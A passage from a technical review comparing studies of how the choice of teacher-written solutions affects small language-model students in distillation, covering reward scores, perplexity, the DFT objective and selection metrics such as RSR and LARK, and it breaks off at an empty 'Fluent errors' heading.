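The two columns rank the sets in opposite orders. Qian and colleagues describe each accuracy as an average over 16 sampled answers, but the AIME and AMC scores for their Qwen students all correspond to whole numbers of problems, as if each student had answered each problem once. If so, the student trained on its own solutions got 102 more answers right out of 1,517 than the student trained on GPT-5.2's, a difference of about four standard errors. Its lead over the student trained on the edited solutions is 58 answers, or 2.3 standard errors, and 27 of the 58 come from one benchmark, Minerva Math.

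The experiment used only problems that the student could already solve within eight attempts, so a strong generator could not use its main advantage, which is solving harder problems. GPT-5.2 could presumably have solved many of the other 66,000, and the student might have learned more from those. The experiment therefore tests which way of writing a solution teaches best when the student can already solve the problem.

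### What the edits changed

One of the paper's examples asks for Anna's age. Kati is in high school. At some time in the past, Anna was two years older than Kati is now, and three years from now Anna will be four times as old as Kati was at that past time. The student drops a term from its equation and gets $5a = 8k - 3$, where $a$ is Anna's age and $k$ is Kati's. It then tries $k = 13, 14, 15$ and $16$ until $a$ is a whole number, and answers 25, which happens to be correct. GPT-5.2's edit restores the missing term, giving $5a = 8k + 5$, and replaces the trial and error with a divisibility argument. Since $8k$ must be divisible by 5 and Kati is in high school, $k$ is 15 and $a$ is again 25.

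A reward model should score the edited solution higher, because the original reached the right answer by luck. But the edit also replaced a line-by-line search with a shorter argument in modular arithmetic. Qian and colleagues propose that such edits should help the student by repairing the logic, but also make the text less like anything the student would write, and therefore harder to learn from.

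Token counts show how the style changed. GPT-5.2 tends to write "a+3=8k" where the student writes "a + 3 = 8k", and the student's tokenizer treats a symbol with a space before it as a different token from the same symbol without one. In the edited set, the equals sign with a space before it fell from 2.5% of all tokens to 1.0%, and "the" fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The backslash without a space before it, which starts LaTeX math commands, rose from 2.4% to 5.9%. The edited solutions were also 19% shorter, but length alone can't explain the students' results, because the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch were about as long as the student's.

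To measure how unfamiliar each set was, the team computed its perplexity under the student:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the student gives to token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity was 1.52 for the student's own solutions, 1.85 for the edited ones, 1.89 for NuminaMath's and 2.69 for GPT-5.2's. Qian and colleagues treat perplexity as a measure of adaptation cost, the effort the student has to spend on learning the form of a text.

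They also split each solution into quarters and report that the order of perplexities is the same in every quarter. The student's solutions always have the lowest perplexity and GPT-5.2's the highest. But the edited solutions have higher perplexity than NuminaMath's in the last three quarters (1.73, 1.68 and 1.80, against 1.59, 1.54 and 1.67), and the student trained on them was still better.

### Correcting solutions in the student's style

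If unfamiliar style causes the harm, correcting the student's mistakes without changing its style should help. Qian and colleagues tested this with what they call style-aligned refinement. They gave the editing model new instructions to fix mathematical errors while keeping the language indistinguishable from the student's draft, and to write loose, spaced-out mathematics rather than compact "textbook" notation. One version used GPT-5.2 as the editor, and another used Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the student's family.

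| Training solutions | Mean reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy with DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02% |
| Style-aligned, GPT-5.2 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.21% |
| NuminaMath | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28% |
| Edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06% |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06% |
| Style-aligned, Qwen | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.12% |

The solutions that Qwen corrected had the lowest reward score and the lowest perplexity, and they trained the best student. In the birthday problem, Qwen's correction keeps the student's search through Kati's possible ages. Qian and colleagues conclude that repairing a solution's logic helps when the student can easily absorb the way the repair is written.

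The evidence that repair helped is weak. Qwen's corrections beat the student's uncorrected solutions by only 2.1 points, less than the standard error of the difference between two of these averages, which is about 2.9 points. Qian and colleagues also call 39.12 a peak, so it may be the highest score during training. The 5.1-point gain over GPT-5.2's ordinary edits is more convincing, but both the instructions and the editor changed. Having Qwen edit the solutions under the ordinary instructions would have separated the two effects.

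The GPT-5.2 version best isolates the effect of style because only the instructions changed, while the editor and the drafts stayed the same. Student accuracy rose by 4.2 points, which supports the idea that style matters. However, the reward score also rose, from 1.70 to 1.81, so in this comparison the higher-scoring set trained the better student.

It isn't clear which part of the style mattered. Perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.78. Qian and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate from 1 to 5 how well 3,543 solutions preserved the content of the student's originals. The ordinary edits scored 4.26 and GPT-5.2's style-aligned edits scored 4.07, so the better training set was slightly further from the student's own reasoning. Many of the style-aligned solutions had gained a heading about "key elements" or a self-check. The student typically assigned the word "Key" a probability of about 3 in a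 million, which raised the set's perplexity but did no visible harm to the student.

The rank correlation with accuracy over the six sets is −0.66 for the reward score and −0.94 for perplexity. If all 720 possible orderings of the six sets were equally likely, a correlation at least as strong as −0.66, in either direction, would occur 17.5% of the time, so the reward result could easily be chance. For the perplexity correlation, the figure is 1.7%, but this overstates the evidence because four of the six sets started from the same drafts and so aren't independent.

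The six points are even weaker evidence that perplexity predicts accuracy better than the reward score does. The two measures rank the sets identically except for GPT-5.2's style-aligned edits, and without that set both correlations would be exactly −1.

### Why the training objective matters

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the student's own solutions fell to second, with an average accuracy of 22.74%. GPT-5.2's solutions gave 23.26%, the edited ones 19.60% and NuminaMath's 16.72%. The difference between the top two is only 13 answers out of 1,517, well within the noise. Across these four sets, the reward score and perplexity each had a rank correlation of 0.2 with accuracy, so neither predicted it well. Qian and colleagues report style-aligned results only with DFT.

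The results for other students also depend on the objective:

| Student | Ordinary, own solutions | Ordinary, GPT-5.2's | DFT, own solutions | DFT, GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.74% | 23.26% | 37.06% | 30.02% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.46% | 29.16% | 44.96% | 36.64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.92% | 2.38% | 5.54% | 4.00% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 7.50% | 10.54% | 19.14% | 16.66% |

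With DFT, training on the student's own solutions gives the best results in all four rows. With ordinary fine-tuning, it does so in two. One of those is for a Llama model that answers so few questions correctly that three AMC problems account for more than half of the lead. DeepSeek-Math does clearly better with ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5.2's solutions.

DFT comes from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes $-\log p$ for each token of the training text. Wu and colleagues rewrote its gradient as a reinforcement learning update in which the model gets a reward for reproducing the training text, divided by the probability that it would have done so. An unlikely text therefore causes a huge update. Their remedy is to multiply the loss by the same probability:

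$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t.$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The gradient of each term is then simply $-\nabla p_t$, so DFT in effect maximizes the probability itself instead of its logarithm. For a token with probability $p$, ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the token's raw score with a force of $1-p$, and DFT with a force of $p(1-p)$:

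| Probability of the training token | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to DFT has a large effect. Wu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had an average accuracy of 15.9%, on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 18.0% and DFT raised it to 31.6%. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the switch added 14.6 points on the NuminaMath set, more than the 9.1-point gap between the best and worst of the six training sets under DFT.

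DFT could favour familiar text because the student learns little from unlikely tokens. *PriFT* (2026) similarly describes DFT as emphasizing tokens the model already supports. In the first quarter of GPT-5.2's edited solutions, for example, the word "use" has a typical probability of about 1 in 3,300. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability up at nearly full strength, while DFT barely raises it. Text by another model contains more such tokens, and some of them may carry the reasoning the student lacks.

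Training the student on its own text with DFT also makes it more consistent. Suppose that at some step the student writes the right continuation 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If its training text contains the two in the same proportions, ordinary fine-tuning leaves the probability $p$ of the right continuation at 0.7. DFT maximizes $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. An answer check removes some of the wrong continuations, but DFT still pushes the student toward whichever continuation is more common in the remaining text.

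This matters because Qian and colleagues tested their students at temperature 1, where the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities. A more consistent student makes fewer random errors, even if it has learned no new mathematics. Testing at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, would show how much of the advantage of training on its own solutions remains.

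The results under the two objectives also count against the proposed mechanism. If unfamiliar tokens are hard to learn, they should do the most harm under ordinary fine-tuning, which gives them the most weight. DFT should then narrow the gap between the student's own text and GPT-5.2's. But for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, training on its own text was 0.5 points worse than training on GPT-5.2's under ordinary fine-tuning and 7.0 points better under DFT. The difficulty of adapting to unfamiliar tokens may still matter, but it can't explain this reversal by itself. A more direct explanation is that DFT gives more weight to tokens the student already expects.

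Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Beyond the Answer*, also found evidence that unlikely tokens can do harm. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, they experimented with the same student and NuminaMath data. Training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest probabilities worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens, and training on the least likely tokens sharply reduced performance. They treat DFT as essentially the same as the loss $-p$, which raised the student's average accuracy from 17.0% to 32.8% in their main comparison.

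However, Li and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how well the student already knows the subject. On medical questions, $-p$ and the ordinary loss performed about equally well. On puzzles that require decoding words drawn in decorative text characters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 35.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and none after training with $-p$. The student assigned the correct tokens in these puzzles a probability of about 0.01, so $-p$ provided almost no training signal. The preference for familiar solutions could therefore be much weaker, or disappear, in subjects where the student needs to learn something new. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics.

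### Other reward models and settings

Qian and colleagues scored the six sets with two more reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-27B and Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Both gave the student's own solutions the lowest scores, which they take as evidence that the paradox doesn't depend on one evaluator. But the rank correlation between score and accuracy is only −0.26 for Skywork, and for Nemotron it is slightly positive, at 0.20. Nemotron gave its highest scores to GPT-5.2's style-aligned edits, which trained the second-best student, and scored the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch almost as low as the student's own.

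All three reward models give low scores to the student's writing, but only Alibaba's comes close to ranking the training sets backwards. It scores Qwen's style-aligned corrections below the uncorrected solutions, while Skywork and Nemotron score them above. The best training set therefore had the lowest reward score only under Alibaba's model.

The team also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. All of these runs used DFT:

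| Learning rate | Batch size | Student's own | Edited by GPT-5.2 | Written by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 128 | 36.16% | 34.72% | 32.96% |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 35.42% | 35.26% | 33.60% |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 39.36% | 33.96% | 30.32% |
| 0.00005 | 256 | 37.06% | 34.06% | 30.02% |

The order is the same in every row, but the size of the effect varies a lot. The student's own solutions beat GPT-5.2's by 1.8 to 9.0 points and the edited ones by as little as 0.2. The higher learning rate improves results with the student's own solutions but worsens them with GPT-5.2's, possibly because DFT can pull a model away from its starting point and destabilize training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a penalty for drifting. Text that already resembles the student's output may be safer at high learning rates.

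The third row also weakens the case for style-aligned repair. With a batch size of 128, the student's uncorrected solutions gave 39.36%, slightly above the best style-aligned result. Changing the batch size helped the student as much as having a 72-billion-parameter model correct its mathematics. The paper doesn't include a style-aligned run at the smaller batch size, which might have put style-aligned repair ahead again.

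### Familiar text in other studies

The idea that students learn better from familiar wording is older than DFT. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) had GPT-4 answer algebra problems and paraphrase its answers, then sorted the versions by their perplexity under the student. A Mistral model reached 30% accuracy when trained on the low-perplexity versions and 23% when trained on the high-perplexity ones. GPT-4 wrote both sets with the same intended meaning, so this is better evidence for the effect of wording than a comparison between GPT-5.2 and the student.

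In another example, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that small Qwen students learned more from summaries by Qwen3-14B than from summaries by GPT-5-mini or human experts. The students' median perplexity was lowest on Qwen3-14B's summaries (9.7 to 19.3, depending on the student) and highest on the experts' (34.1 to 76.5). The perplexity ranking matches the students' results, but there are only three sources, and Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the students.

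Low perplexity isn't enough to make a good training set, since Chandra and colleagues' fabricated solutions were almost as predictable to their student as correct ones. Qian and colleagues had already removed solutions with wrong answers from the student's set, so they didn't need perplexity to separate right from wrong. A student also learns nothing from text it can predict perfectly, so *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) treats surprising tokens as informative.

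Qian and colleagues discuss two studies that seem to contradict theirs. In OpenMathInstruct-2, the stronger generator did better. Qian and colleagues point out that the solutions in that study all followed one concise format and that rules then cleaned up dense arithmetic, which would have reduced differences in style. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, weaker generators did better for the same computing budget, but stronger ones sometimes did better for the same number of solutions. Qian and colleagues suggest that in those cases the stronger generators' style suited the students, so better logic could decide the outcome.

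That may be right, but they don't report the perplexity of either study's data under its students. Without that measurement, they could attribute any strong generator's success to compatible style. The training objective is a simpler explanation. Both studies appeared before DFT, and under ordinary fine-tuning GPT-5.2's solutions matched or beat the student's own for two of Qian and colleagues' four students. The contrary findings may hardly conflict with theirs once the training objective is the same.

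### Scores within one source

Each reward score in the study is an average over a whole training set, so the comparisons concern the generator offset $d$. A filter that used Alibaba's reward model to choose among all six versions of each solution would tend to favour GPT-5.2's, and a student trained with DFT would probably do worse as a result. But the averages don't show how well a reward model ranks one generator's solutions against each other.

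The team could have tested this with the solutions it had. The student made eight attempts at each problem, and many problems must have produced several correct solutions, from which the team kept one without ranking them. Training one student on the highest-scoring correct solution to each problem, and another on the lowest-scoring one, would hold the problems and the generator fixed. If the scores carried useful information about the student's own solutions, the first student would do better, and a developer could rank each generator's solutions separately even where ranking them together does harm.

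## Eleven generators and five students

Six training sets and one main student are too few to show how well a score predicts learning. Yang, Lai and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* Eleven reasoning models each generated three traces for each of the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The team trained five students on each generator's traces with ordinary fine-tuning, making 55 generator-student pairings. Because the problems were the same for every generator, the choice of problems can't explain any difference between the results.

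The table shows eight of the eleven generators. Accuracies are averages over two years of AIME, one year of AMC (an easier school competition) and MATH500.

| Generator | Its own accuracy | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
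| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

(The paper prints R1's result with Qwen2.5-7B as both 47.3 and 47.8. Only 47.8 reproduces its rank correlations.)

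A generator's accuracy only weakly predicts its students' accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B solves more problems than Qwen3-8B, but students trained on its traces scored 8 to 13 points lower than those trained on Qwen3-8B's. Across all eleven generators, the rank correlation with student accuracy averages 0.23 for generator accuracy and 0.01 for generator size. All four Qwen students scored higher with QwQ's traces than with R1's, while the Llama student scored a point lower, so a shared model family may explain part of QwQ's success in OpenThoughts.

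### What a score that ignores the student could achieve

The best generator also depends on the student. It was QwQ for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking for Llama and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen3-14B gained 4.9 points more from R1 than from Nemotron-Super, while Qwen2.5-3B gained 3.4 points more from Nemotron-Super than from R1. A reward model that takes only the problem and the trace as input produces the same ranking for every student, but no single ranking fits all five.

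But the five students mostly agree on how the generators rank. Averaging their rankings gives the fixed ranking that fits them best, and its rank correlation with each student's results averages about 0.93. Always using QwQ would have lowered the students' results by only 0.6 points on average compared with using each student's best generator. A quality score that ignores the student can therefore reach an average correlation of at most about 0.93, which is still high, at least for these five students, four of which are Qwen models. A score that falls far below that does so mainly because it ranks the generators badly for all five students.

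### Surprisal, rank and their ratio

Yang and colleagues propose a score that does use the student. It needs two numbers for each token of a trace. Surprisal is $s_k = -\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the student gives to token $k$ after reading everything before it. (Perplexity, which Qian and colleagues used, is the exponential of average surprisal.) Rank is the token's place in the student's list of possible next tokens:

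$$r_k = 1 + \text{the number of tokens with a higher probability}.$$

The Rank-Surprisal Ratio divides one sum by the other, and lower is better:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

Clipping the ranks at 100 stops a few very odd tokens from dominating the sum, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. Here are three invented four-token sequences:

| Sequence | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of clipped ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
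|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
| In between | 0.08, 0.45, 0.90, 0.20 | 4, 1, 1, 2 | 8 | 5.04 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.0005, 0.30, 0.001, 0.30 | 350, 1, 180, 1 | 202 | 16.92 | 11.9 |

Without clipping, the unfamiliar sequence would score 31.4. The in-between sequence scores best because the student gives its tokens low probability but still ranks them among its leading alternatives.

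The familiar sequence teaches little because ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the student's predictions for tokens it already expects. Fine-tuning does greatly change its predictions for unfamiliar tokens, so it is less clear why training on them fails. Yang and colleagues think the student can't connect such text with patterns it already has. One of their examples is a GPT-OSS-20B trace containing the note "Check no extra trick", whose four words rank 153rd, 504th, 18th and 1,414th in Qwen2.5-7B's predictions.

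These are the averages for that student on real traces:

| Generator | Surprisal | Clipped rank | RSR | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

QwQ's and R1's traces have almost the same surprisal, so surprisal alone can't distinguish them. But R1's tokens rank lower among the student's predictions, and the student learned less from R1's traces.

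The three generators with the highest surprisal, the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote the shortest traces, averaging 2,600 to 3,800 tokens against 8,800 to 13,100 for the others. Students trained on these traces may have done badly because the traces were short or because they were unfamiliar, and this experiment can't separate the two.

### Judges and word counts against the ratio

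Yang and colleagues compared RSR with other measures, but not with a trained reward model. The closest was a language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, which graded each trace from 0 to 1 based on accuracy, logic, completeness, efficiency and presentation. A cruder measure, rule-based quality, combines a trace's length with the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

The team tested each measure in three ways. They correlated its average for each generator with the students' accuracy, used it to pick one of the 33 traces for each problem, and used it to pick one of six candidate generators based on only 200 traces from each. The accuracies below are averages over the five students, and the last column uses each measure's first-choice generator.

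| Measure | Rank correlation | Picking traces | Picking a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.33 | – | – |
| Trace length | 0.53 | 44.5 | 43.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.52 | 48.5 | 43.7 |
| Rule-based quality | 0.65 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| Low surprisal | 0.49 | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Small gradient | 0.55 | 47.7 | – |
| RSR | 0.86 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

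The judge was worse than the word count at predicting which generators produce good training data. Its top choice, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, ranked seventh or eighth of the eleven for every student, worse than a random pick would on average. The judge is itself a Qwen3 model, and its four highest average scores all went to Qwen3 models. Much of its average correlation of 0.52 comes from the three short-trace generators, which it scored low and which produced poor training data. Without them, its average correlation falls below 0.1, while RSR's is still about 0.7.

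Picking traces for each problem is a fairer use of a judge, and there the judge gained 4.6 points over random choice, about 60% of RSR's gain. But training on QwQ's traces without any selection averaged 50.1, better than the judge's picks and only 1.2 points below RSR's. Between 45% and 77% of the traces RSR picked were QwQ's, depending on the student. Choosing one good generator would have achieved most of what RSR did, but only if someone had known beforehand which one to choose.

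Measuring fit to each specific student also matters less than the idea's name suggests. Selecting a generator by RSR gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students. Computing every student's RSR with Qwen3-14B lowered the average correlation only to 0.79, still above every rival measure. RSR may work well mainly because it identifies traces that suit small models in general.

The 0.86 warrants some caution. Each student contributes only eleven points, and all five share the same generators. Raising the clipping threshold from 100 to 500 gives 0.82, but halving it to 50 gives 0.70, the same as removing it. Yang and colleagues call the metric robust to reasonable variation, which seems generous given the drop at 50.

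The low-surprisal row also casts some doubt on the proposal in *From Weeks to Hours* to choose the generator whose opening tokens have the lowest loss under the untrained student. In Yang and colleagues' test, Magistral-Small had the lowest surprisal for every student, and it was a worse teacher than a random pick. But they averaged surprisal over whole traces, and the result could be different for the opening, where a model mostly restates the problem. When choosing problems, *From Weeks to Hours* instead drops those with lower loss as too easy, measuring the loss after slightly perturbing the student's parameters.

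### Two trained reward models

The missing comparison with reward models comes from Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring the Curriculum*. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote solutions to questions from five benchmarks, two in mathematics and three in commonsense or science, each using four prompting methods. The team drew 17 training sets from each benchmark's pool and trained eight students, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then correlated various measures of each set with the students' accuracy:

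| Measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | −0.55 |
| Compatibility-Adjusted Reward | 0.47 |
| Data-Model Compatibility | 0.61 |

The smaller, newer reward model predicts accuracy moderately well, but so does perplexity with its sign reversed, which requires no reward model. The study design also somewhat favored the reward models. Six of the 17 sets were samples from the top, middle and bottom thirds of the pool, ranked by quality score, which guarantees large differences in quality between sets.

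Compatibility-Adjusted Reward, from *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), combines a reward score with the fit between generator and student. It beat the alternatives in that paper, but here it did worse than the better reward model alone.

Huang and colleagues' own metric, Data-Model Compatibility (DMC), uses three quantities. $Q$ is the reward score. $D$ is relative difficulty, the logarithm of the trace's perplexity with the question divided by its perplexity without it. $C$ is the student's capability, from 0 to 1, based on how probable it finds 100 high-quality traces. The metric blends a formula for weak students with one for strong students:

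$$\text{DMC} = (1-f)\,M_{\text{weak}} + f\,M_{\text{strong}}, \qquad f = \frac{C^2}{C^2 + (1-C)^2}.$$

For weak students, $M_{\text{weak}} = 2.1D + 5\sqrt{Q}$ when $Q$ is above 1.1, and zero otherwise. For strong students, $M_{\text{strong}} = 5Q\,e^{-0.1(D-0.056)}$. Halving the perplexity ratio changes $M_{\text{strong}}$ by only 7%, so difficulty hardly matters for strong students and DMC is close to the reward score.

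The team found these formulas by an automated search for the highest average correlation with student accuracy, so DMC's small lead over the reward model partly reflects fitting. Its use in selection is a better test. For each benchmark, the team took the top 12.5% of the pool by each measure and trained Qwen2.5-3B on it for the same number of steps:

| Selection | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC | MATH | GSM8K |
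|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.2 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 10.6 | 64.8 |
| Reward score | 66.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 56.8 | 73.4 |
| Compatibility-Adjusted Reward | 56.8 | 70.6 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 73.8 |
| DMC | 67.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| DMC, reselected each epoch | 68.5 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 69.0 | 79.2 |

This is the strongest result for a reward model as a filter, and it includes the random control that many other experiments lack. Reward selection won on all five benchmarks, but the 46-point gain on MATH is hard to attribute to better reasoning. The student scored 10.2% before training and 11.4% after training on the entire pool, which looks more like a problem with answer format or runaway output that selection happened to fix. On the other four benchmarks, selecting by reward score gained 5.8 points on average, and fixed DMC added one more.

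The pool probably helped too. Its traces were ordinary step-by-step solutions, not long thinking trajectories, and selecting from all of them also meant selecting questions. The result still suggests that a good reward model can be useful for filtering conventional solutions, whereas Yang and colleagues' judge struggled to rank long traces from reasoning models.

### The same pool design with different results

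In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the makers of TrajSelector, also chose from 33 traces by eleven generators for each of 5,000 problems. They wanted the traces on which the student's loss would fall fastest. Measuring this speed directly means computing a gradient for every trace, so LARK estimates it from the student's predictions.

For each token, LARK takes the squared distance between the student's predicted probabilities and the token actually in the trace:

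$$b = (1-p)^2 + \sum_{v} p_v^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the trace's token and the sum runs over all other tokens $v$. Suppose $p$ is 0.1. If one rival token has the remaining 0.9, then $b$ is 1.62. If hundreds of tokens share it, $b$ is about 0.81. Surprisal is 2.30 in both cases, so only $b$ registers that the student had one specific wrong idea. Averaging $b$ and the surprisal $\ell$ over trace $k$ gives a score proportional to

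$$2b_k - \ell_k\,\frac{\bar b}{\bar \ell},$$

where the bars are averages over all the candidates for that problem. A very familiar trace has $b$ and $\ell$ near zero, so its score is near zero. For a very unfamiliar one, $\ell$ can grow without limit while $b$ can't exceed 2, so the score eventually turns negative. This arrives at the same preference as RSR by a different route.

The team trained three students on one selected trace per problem. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is right, and the figures are averages over AIME, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MATH500:

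| Selection | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 |
| Longest | 41.5 | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Rule-based quality | 47.8 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| Language-model judge | 48.7 | 22.7 | 30.1 |
| Lowest surprisal | 46.4 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| RSR | 50.9 | 22.5 | 32.4 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 26.3 | 41.1 |

Neither quality measure beat random choice overall. The judge's advantage from the earlier study disappeared, and RSR's advantage over random choice shrank from 7.3 points to 1.2. LARK beat random choice by 7.7 points. The team tested each trained student with three random seeds but appears to have trained it only once.

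The two studies disagree about generators as well as metrics. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each generator separately, the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-reasoning-plus were among the best sources. In Yang and colleagues' study, they were the three worst for the same student. A tighter limit on output length in Yu's study could explain the reversal, because those three generators write the shortest traces. Two other results fit that explanation. Picking the longest trace lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score by 7 points in Yu's study and by almost nothing in Yang's. And the student trained on RSR's picks solved 67% of MATH500 in Yu's study with five chances per problem, against an average of 87% per attempt in Yang's, so something in Yu's setup was holding it back.

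Whatever the cause, a trace's teaching value evidently depends on how developers train and test the student as well as on who the student is. Length of training is one clear example. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, trained students on either the more familiar or the less familiar of the available solutions by Qwen and Gemma models. These are averages over ten benchmarks, using each student's best checkpoint:

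| Student | Familiar, 1 epoch | Unfamiliar, 1 epoch | Familiar, 5 epochs | Unfamiliar, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one epoch, or pass through the data, students trained on familiar solutions did much better than those trained on unfamiliar ones. After five epochs, those trained on unfamiliar solutions did slightly better. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, still did 7.8 points better with familiar solutions after five epochs, and it often fell into repetition when trained on unfamiliar ones. Whether a solution is too unfamiliar therefore depends partly on how long the student trains. All the students in these studies are also small, at 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may learn well from even less familiar text.

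### What the trace adds to the answer

So far, teaching value has meant the student's accuracy after training, usually compared with another set of traces. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li and colleagues ask what a trace adds to the bare answer. For a given student and test, they define the teaching utility of a set of traces as

$$U = M(\text{trained on traces and answers}) - M(\text{trained on answers only}),$$

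where $M$ is accuracy or another measure of performance. Both runs use the same questions, starting model, number of updates and sampling schedule. If $U$ is negative, the student would have learned more with the reasoning deleted.

The definition matters because a model can learn a lot from answers alone. The team trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. They tested the model on new MuSiQue questions and on two benchmarks it hadn't been trained for: 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has similar questions, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long documents. The first two columns count exact matches with the reference answer.

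| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| Lowest surprisal | 54.6 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| RSR | 56.8 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| LARK | 53.9 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 64.0 |

On MuSiQue itself, traces selected by surprisal, RSR or LARK were worth about as much as no traces at all. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they were worth 12 to 15 points. A developer who tested only on the source task would conclude that the reasoning was useless, and one who tested only on transfer would throw out answer-only training. (These comparisons don't measure $U$ exactly, because the selected sets cover 2,477 questions and the answer-only set covers 4,000.)

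RSR and LARK also lose most of their advantage over plain surprisal here. Each score in the first two columns comes from 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the three methods are within 3 points of each other in both columns. RSR and LARK were developed on mathematics, and their lead there may not carry over to other subjects. The experiment does not include a reward model or judge as a baseline.

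REDIST, the team's own rewriting method, has a larger model edit the student's drafts and keeps the version that best helps an untrained copy of the student reach the answer. RSR, by contrast, can only choose from a fixed pool, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. When the larger model wrote its explanations without seeing the student's drafts, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 48.3%, below the untrained student's.

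### Fluent errors

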